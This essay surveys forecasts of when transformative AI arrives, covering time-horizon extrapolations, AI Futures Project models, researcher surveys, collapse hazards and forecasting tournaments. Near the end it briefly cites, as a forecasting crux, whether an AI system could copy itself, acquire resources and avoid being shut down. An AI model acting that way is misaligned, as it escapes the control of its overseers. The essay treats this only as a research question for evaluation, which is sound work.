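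A doubling may also be easier at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) lets the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth during the earlier period may have come from crossing this flat stretch. Outside it, difficulty rose at a fairly steady rate, which mildly supports extrapolating from 27 hours. Tasks too long to have been tested could still include another flat stretch, or a steep one.

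### When AI speeds up AI research

A constant doubling time leaves out the possibility that AI systems will help build their successors. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, built a model around this feedback. Its main quantity is *effective compute*, the computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Software improves as researchers write code and run experiments, and AI adds to their coding labour and later to their "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. As the software improves, so does the AI, which then does more of the research.

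The feedback has to overcome some resistance. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much labour a faster pace requires. Suppose software supplies a share *s* of the growth in effective compute and bigger training runs supply the rest. To double the total growth rate without faster growth in computation, software progress must speed up by a factor of

$$x = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

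If *s* is between a half and two-thirds, *x* is between 2.5 and 3. But researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each, labour has to increase by a factor of *x* squared, or roughly six to nine. Ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes even more labour. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase for a company whose progress AI has doubled. Staff at Anthropic informally reported an increase of about twelvefold.

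The project's first milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI that a leading company would value more for coding than all its human software engineers. The original model used METR's horizon to estimate when this would arrive, and the team has often changed the model's inputs. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median forecast of one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, it shortened the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about seven months.

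By August the team preferred another measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any particular horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They turned to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A factor of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The wait is then

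$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. A third method, which extrapolates the revenue of AI companies, gave a similar date. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since the authors chose the inputs for all three.

The full model adds the feedback, and each author then adjusted its output by judgement.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
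|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by forty years on the latest. According to the AI Futures Project, one reason for the long tails is that computing power and the research workforce will eventually grow more slowly. If AI has not arrived by the early 2030s, each year after that will bring less progress than the years before it.

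Three months later the forecasts moved again, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would do better with alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Automating all white-collar work is far more demanding than automating coding, but less demanding than HLMI, which includes physical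 work.

Several simple extrapolations support these dates, giving results from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date, a median of February 2027, comes from the full model. Lifland and his co-authors ran it with many random inputs and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. Such runs were rare and had unusual inputs. If something missing from the model caused the acceleration, these runs are a poor guide to what happens next. When Lifland and his co-authors also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the median date moved later.

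Everything here relies on one investigation of one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. If progress had sped up by only 1.3 times and AI caused 80% of that, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. In a separate test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

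Critics have also attacked the shape of the project's curves. The physicist who blogs as titotal showed in 2025 that the *AI 2027* model often assumed each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite sum:

$$d + 0.9d + 0.81d + \dots = 10d$$

With *d* at 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after three years, whatever its starting length. The same assumption would move the date for the ten-year requirement in the earlier table from September 2029 to October 2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge that people disagree strongly about this acceleration and it can change the forecast enormously, which is one reason they moved to uplift. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the *AI 2027* forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other contributors expected.

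Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test such models as severely as they test climate models, by comparing predictions with outcomes. The project has done some of this itself. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the opposite error in his own trend extrapolations, which had been too slow.

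### Arguments for much later dates

A long time horizon might not make an AI system very useful. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people, unwritten goals and knowledge of what happened last month. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or an outside contractor, who would be slower than someone familiar with the project. Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but 90% horizons of only hours or days.

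METR's newest tests show the same unevenness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind many recent gains, works best where a computer can check the answer, so AI may improve more slowly at choosing a research direction than at coding. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

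*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stays at 33, the delay is a modest five doublings, which take 18 months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. A permanently slower rate could add decades to the delay. However, four months is a short period for establishing a rate, and the internal figures may include tasks that nobody could have completed. Anthropic, which might be ahead, has not published comparable data.

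Economists have a more general reason for doubt. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/k}$$

With *a* at 90%, the job can get at most ten times faster, however large *k* becomes. In a drug company, for example, AI might design molecules in an afternoon, but clinical trials would still take years to show whether a drug is safe. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within that time, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. The 4.6% reflects the AI of 2023, so the estimate is a poor guide to systems that can do most office work, but the method still shows why transformative AI could come long after impressive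 AI.

The strength of the bottleneck argument depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. In Cotra's calculation, a hundred times more research labour makes software progress ten times faster even with the same computers. If progress instead required labour and experiments in fixed proportions, extra labour alone would achieve nothing. METR's finding at Anthropic, if it is right, is evidence against such a strict limit at present, but it doesn't rule out a tighter limit later, when AI has taken over the easy tasks and researchers are waiting only for experiments.

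Physical work is probably the best reason to expect HLMI and full automation of labour later than these models suggest. None of METR's tasks involves physical work such as lifting a patient or repairing a roof. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* observes that robotics is lagging, which makes a threshold that includes it harder to meet. HLMI only requires that robots able to do this work be feasible and cheap, and AI might design them quickly, but replacing most manual workers would also require building them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate the world would have a billion in about 60 years, or in about eight if the number doubled every year.

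### War, depression and failures of supply

None of these models includes a term for a disaster. Cotra's 2020 model assumes that the economy grows smoothly and chips get cheaper, and it estimates the year when a training run becomes affordable. Extrapolations of time horizons are based on years that included a pandemic and a chip shortage, so the trend already reflects mild disruptions, but it doesn't reflect a war over Taiwan. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible", and its November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. These conditions mainly concern regulation and voluntary pauses. The inputs for computing power grow more slowly over time, but they never collapse.

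How much the omission matters depends on how long AI takes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance that war, pandemic or depression would derail AGI over about twenty years, which is 2.5% a year. The table compares that rate with the illustrative 0.2% a year for a halting collapse.

| Wait for AI if nothing intervenes | Halting collapse comes first | Serious disruption comes first |
|---|---|---|
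| 2 years | 0.4% | 5% |
| 10 years | 2% | 22% |
| 30 years | 6% | 53% |

Cotra's original median was 30 years away, so leaving out disruptions was a serious gap in her forecast, even if most would only have caused a delay. The omission hardly matters for someone who expects AI in 2028. The 2.5% annual rate may be too low for the next few years, when AI companies depend on unusually heavy investment and a few chip factories, but even at twice that rate, the chance of disruption over two years would be only about 10%.

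If half the growth in AI capability comes from larger training runs, a halt in chip deliveries tomorrow would raise the doubling time from 3.6 months to at least 7.2, even though software would keep improving on the existing chips. The date for meeting the ten-year requirement would then move from September 2029 to August 2032 or later. The superforecasters' 14% chance of a Taiwan conflict within five years implies about 9% within three, so this risk adds roughly three months to the average date, and less if the conflict comes late in the period. The choice between the two required horizons in the earlier table moves the date by at least two years.

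A deliberate halt could matter more than any of these. Lifland and his co-authors argue that companies should pause or slow the development of frontier AI now, and that an international agreement should follow. If governments took that advice, the forecasts for 2027 would fail. The forecasts assume no such intervention, so their failure would not show whether the model was right.

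## Surveys of researchers and individual estimates

Every model of AI progress has inputs that somebody chose by judgement. A survey instead asks many people for their judgement directly. Researchers have polled one another about machine intelligence since 1972. There is much less material on collapse, mainly one conference poll and a few estimates by individual authors.

### Fifty years of polls

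In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie published one of the earliest polls, which asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show adult human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom give the results as 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These figures add up to 62, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. Either way, the median answer is 50 years, or about 2022.

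| When asked | Who answered | Response rate | Threshold | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | not known | Adult human level | about 2022 (middle answer) |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference | 41% | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 21% | HLMI | 2061 |
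| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 17% | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |

Sandberg and Bostrom ran the 2011 poll, Müller and Bostrom ran the next one, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the last three. Only some of her respondents received the HLMI question. In 2016, 259 did, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), and in 2023, 1,714 did. The 2022 and 2023 results were published together in a journal in October 2025, two years after the last responses.

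The dates in the table do not form a trend, because the surveys used different thresholds and asked different people. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date varied between the four groups questioned. It was 2040 for attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), most of whom were trying to build it, and 65% of them replied. The median was 2048 at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 both for members of the Greek AI association, only 10% of whom replied, and for the hundred most-cited living AI researchers. The AGI conference attendees supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which pulled the overall median towards theirs.

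Estimates differed even more between other audiences. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference gave AI a 50% chance of doing Nobel-quality research by 2045.

Newer surveys exist, but most cover narrower groups. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (AI Digest, 2025) collected answers from 421 people in the winter of 2024–25. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical respondent, in simplified terms, as a junior AI professional who expects HLMI by 2040. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled people at a 2026 meeting for AI safety leaders. A commenter on the survey pointed out that people who expect AI soon are more likely to join the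 field. Grace ran a fourth wave of her survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon".

The 2023 wave is therefore still the usual source for what AI researchers in general expect, although it is three years old. Its respondents thought it would be 22 years before AI could prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish, and AI systems already do this.

### From three answers to one curve

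Nobody in these surveys drew a full probability curve. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Grace and colleagues turned each set of three into a curve by fitting a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and rises towards 1:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here *t* is the number of years from now, *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer chooses *k* and θ to make the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers as small as possible. The combined forecast for each year is the average of everybody's curves:

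$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The 2047 date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Averaging the probabilities for each year limits the effect of extreme answers, which can dominate an average of the years themselves. The median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, but the mean answer was 1,310 years because a few people gave enormous numbers. However, averaging probabilities can produce a forecast that no expert believes. If one expert is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2100, the combined forecast stays at 50% for the 65 years in between.

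Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much the choice of curve and the method of combining answers matter. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it often misses one of a respondent's three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%. More flexible curves fixed this but hardly changed the combined result. The method of combining respondents' answers mattered more. Adamczewski took the median probability in each year instead of the mean, and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations.

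| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (full automation), mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His calculation gives 2110 for full automation, close to the published 2116. The year 2843 is a result of the averaging. A sizeable minority gave full automation almost no chance for centuries, which keeps the mean below 80% during that time, however sure everyone else is.

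He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, but is more confident that any summary should show the disagreement. In his pooled analysis, a quarter of the experts gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. A single date of 2047 hides this spread. Pooling the two questions is harder to defend, since only the HLMI question was conditional on science continuing undisrupted, so the pooled date mixes conditional and unconditional forecasts.

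### Different questions, different dates

Grace and her colleagues asked about the timing of HLMI in two ways. They gave half of the respondents probabilities and asked for the number of years, and the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. They gave the other half numbers of years and asked for the probabilities, and the median answers were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

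After curve-fitting, the 50% date was 2040, 17 years away, for respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 2057, 34 years away, for those who were given years and asked for probabilities. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain the gap. One possible reason is that a sceptic given a year can write 0%, while a sceptic given a probability has to name a year. The same gap appeared in 2016 and 2022. The researchers did not know which version was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which gave a date of 2047.

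The gap between tasks and occupations is larger. In the 2016 survey, the 50% date for full automation of labour was 75 years later than the date for HLMI. The difference was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey. The two thresholds are nearly the same, and expected disruption can explain only a small part of the gap.

The order of the questions may explain more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most popular category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded respondents of particular obstacles. In the preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues add that people may have thought of physical work only when the question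 mentioned occupations.

Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating from these answers at a constant rate gives a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This somewhat supports the earlier date, but someone who misjudged the remaining distance would get both the direct forecast and the extrapolation wrong.

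The answers also changed quickly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The HLMI date had moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. In the next fourteen months it moved thirteen years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two held much the same views as the rest, so the wider sample does not explain the change. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys, and it is reasonable to change a forecast after surprising news.

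Oddly, the forecasts for particular tasks barely moved. Of 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Most of these tasks were forecast to be only about ten years away, so the change was small even in proportion, while the expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third. If researchers had based their HLMI dates on the abilities they expected AI to gain, the two sets of forecasts should have moved together. It seems more likely that many of them answered the HLMI question from a general impression of how fast the field was moving.

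### Who replies, and how much they know

About 85% of the people contacted for the 2023 survey did not take part, and critics worried that those who did were unusually concerned about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that critics accuse of drawing attention away from AI's present harms. Most of this criticism concerns the questions about human extinction, but a biased sample could also distort the forecast dates.

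Grace answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She notes that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get a response rate of about 10%, and that a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. Her invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. She also compared respondents with non-respondents and found that people whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average. They expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than others, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined date slightly earlier.

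She concedes that some bias probably remains, and suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 to see whether their answers differ. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, had similarly proposed inviting 4,000 people at random and paying each respondent $100. The commenter hoped this would also cost less than the roughly $138,000 paid to respondents in 2023. It would if no more than about 35% responded. That would still be more than double the original response rate, so the proposal looks good.

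Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. People who thought AI was a dead end presumably chose other careers, and a higher response rate would not correct for that. Sarma and colleagues also point out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and her colleagues reasonably offer this as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but it also means that most of the dates came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

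Grace and her colleagues reply that an average of many poor guesses can still be accurate. This works when the errors are independent, because they then cancel out. If σ is the typical error of one respondent, *n* the number of respondents and ρ the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If a typical respondent is wrong by 30 years, the average of 1,714 independent respondents would be wrong by about nine months. If the respondents' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would be wrong by about 16 years, and asking another million people would barely reduce that error. AI researchers' errors are probably far from independent, because they read the same papers and use the same systems, and their combined date moved by 13 years in little more than a year.

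A survey of this size is good evidence of what researchers believed in the autumn of 2023 and how widely they disagreed. The narrow confidence interval around the combined forecast shows how well it captures the average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth.

### Opinions about collapse

None of these surveys includes an estimate of how likely respondents thought a "major negative disruption" was, even though two of the survey teams asked people to assume that none would occur. The closest to a survey on collapse is *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), a poll that Sandberg and Bostrom took at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford that July. They asked how likely various dangers were to kill a given number of people before 2100.

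| Danger | Median chance of at least a billion deaths | Median chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| The worst natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |

The median for extinction from any cause, including AI and nanotechnology weapons, was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to think such catastrophes more probable than most people do.

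The poll counted deaths, and a billion deaths, about 15% of humanity in 2008, might or might not halt AI research.

In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the odds that our present civilisation on Earth survives to the end of the century at no better than fifty-fifty. The figure is his overall judgement after reviewing dangers such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and accidents with new technology, not the result of a calculation. He did not define failure to survive, so it is unclear whether a disastrous century followed by a full recovery would count as failure.

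In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent dystopia. AI accounts for the largest part of this risk, at 1 in 10. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. Ord explains the evidence for each danger at length, but the numbers are his own judgements, and he says that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. His figure for nuclear war is low because he thinks humanity would probably recover from one, not because he thinks such a war is unlikely.

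William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that even a catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would probably not end civilisation for good. His reasons include how quickly societies rebuilt after past disasters and the knowledge, equipment and improved crops that survivors would inherit. His main worry is that people are using up the most accessible coal, which survivors might need to industrialise again. His estimate is about eventual recovery, and a collapse followed by a three-century recovery would still count as a halting collapse.

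Converting these estimates to constant yearly hazards makes them easier to compare.

| Estimate | Event | Probability | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation does not survive to 2100 | at least 50% | at least 0.7% |
| Oxford poll, 2008 | Wars kill at least a billion people by 2100 | 30% | 0.39% |
| Oxford poll, 2008 | Extinction by 2100, including by AI | 19% | 0.23% |
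| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years, not from AI | 7–9% | about 0.08% |

The highest hazard is about nine times the lowest, but much of the difference comes from the definitions. Rees and Ord could agree on how likely each disaster is and still give these numbers, if Ord expects people to recover from most of the collapses Rees fears. A halting collapse lies somewhere between the two. The 0.2% a year used earlier as an illustration is within the range of these hazards, although nobody in the table was estimating the chance of a halting collapse.

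### Named estimates of when AI will arrive

People who run AI companies now give much earlier dates than respondents to the 2023 survey did. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg uses the term to mean, roughly, an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. The Free Press Journal reported in October that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis uses a stricter definition, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

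Legg's estimate is easier to use because it has a deadline and a probability. "Two to three years" could mean a 50% or a 90% chance by early 2029. Neither target clearly includes physical work, and neither requires the machines to be cheaper than people, so someone could accept Legg's 65% and still expect HLMI in the 2040s.

Legg has also been unusually consistent. In 2011 he gave 2028 as his date for a 50% chance of human-level AI, when the median at Sandberg and Bostrom's conference was 2050. If AGI arrives around 2028, his forecast will look very impressive, but many people have published dates, and people will remember the ones that were right.

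Both men help run a company that sells AI, so they have a financial reason to sound optimistic, but they also see systems that outsiders don't. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the last 18 months of progress, and found that company leaders had expected slightly too much progress and AI experts in general too little. This finding is a reason to give the leaders' dates more weight than their financial interest alone would suggest, but 18 months of benchmarks and products is a limited test of a forecast about AGI.

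Researchers' wishes could also affect when transformative machine intelligence arrives, if they led to a deliberate slowdown. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the apparent increase may not be real.

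Even at Rees's rate of 0.7% a year, the chance of a collapse within the three years Hassabis estimates is only about 2%. The chance of one before 2116, the survey's date for full automation, is 47%.

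## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and markets

Survey respondents usually work alone, spend a few minutes on each question and lose nothing by being wrong. People who run tournaments, expert panels and markets try to get more careful forecasts by rewarding accuracy, often letting forecasters read one another's reasons, and sometimes recruiting superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Accurate forecasts of an election are simple to reward because the result is soon known, but rewarding accuracy is much harder when the event may be eighty years away or might leave no one able to award the prizes.

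### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or extinction risks in general. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts on questions with early deadlines, for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts, and for predicting what other participants would say.

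The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Those totals include disasters caused by AI, and the tournament also asked about individual dangers separately.

| Cause of a catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|
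| AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| Any cause (all experts) | 9% | 20% |

Medians from different groups do not add up exactly, so the risk from causes other than AI can only be estimated roughly. Subtracting the AI row from the total leaves 7% for superforecasters and 8% for experts, while adding the nuclear and pathogen rows gives 5% and 11%. These figures correspond to hazards of 0.06% to 0.15% a year. This range is much narrower than the one implied by the totals, because the two groups disagreed most about AI. The hazard of a halting collapse could be lower or higher, because a death toll is a poor measure of damage to research.

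The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause human extinction (0.074% against 0.01%), whereas Toby Ord had put the existential risk from pathogens far above that from nuclear war. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%. Forecasters can agree on the total risk but disagree about its main sources.

Forecasters in the tournament also estimated when AGI would arrive, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as referee. As Rose Hadshar reports, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Yet the superforecasters gave only a 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, compared with 25% for the experts. If growth that fast requires AGI, the superforecasters' answers imply less than a 4% chance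 that it would follow by 2100 if AGI arrived by then. Slow adoption or bottlenecks in physical work could justify so low a figure, but it means that a superforecaster's date for AGI is almost no guide to their date for transformative AI.

All these forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did, so their 1% for 2030 deserves little weight now. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well overall on 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

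### Who took part and how the questions were worded

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas and therefore more easily convinced by arguments about the end of the world. This is a guess, since nobody measured the participants' personalities.

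A separate survey of the public showed that people handle small probabilities badly. When the institute asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X", and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems right, but even a thousandth of the effect would be a factor of 750, so a forecaster who writes 0.1% for collapse may mean little more than "very unlikely".

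### Why months of argument changed so little

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Some blamed the format, in which they argued through comment threads and could wait more than a week for a reply. One participant spent about ninety minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, but by the time he received feedback, he had forgotten his reasoning and had to reread his notes.

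Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the stalemate. Participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views rather than weighing it impartially, in a setting where nobody would find out for decades that they were wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

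Rosenberg and colleagues tested some of the other explanations in 2023. They recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven concerned participants were experts whom staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended. Over eight weeks the groups read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

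| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding and laziness do not explain much of the disagreement. The sceptics had little to do with even the small drop in the concerned group's forecasts. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

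The groups then looked for *cruxes*, near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

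The reason lies partly in how forecasts respond to evidence. Suppose a concerned participant gives a 25% chance of catastrophe, and a 20% chance that some crux comes out in the reassuring way. If it does, their forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, it rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present forecast:

$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% \approx 25\%$$

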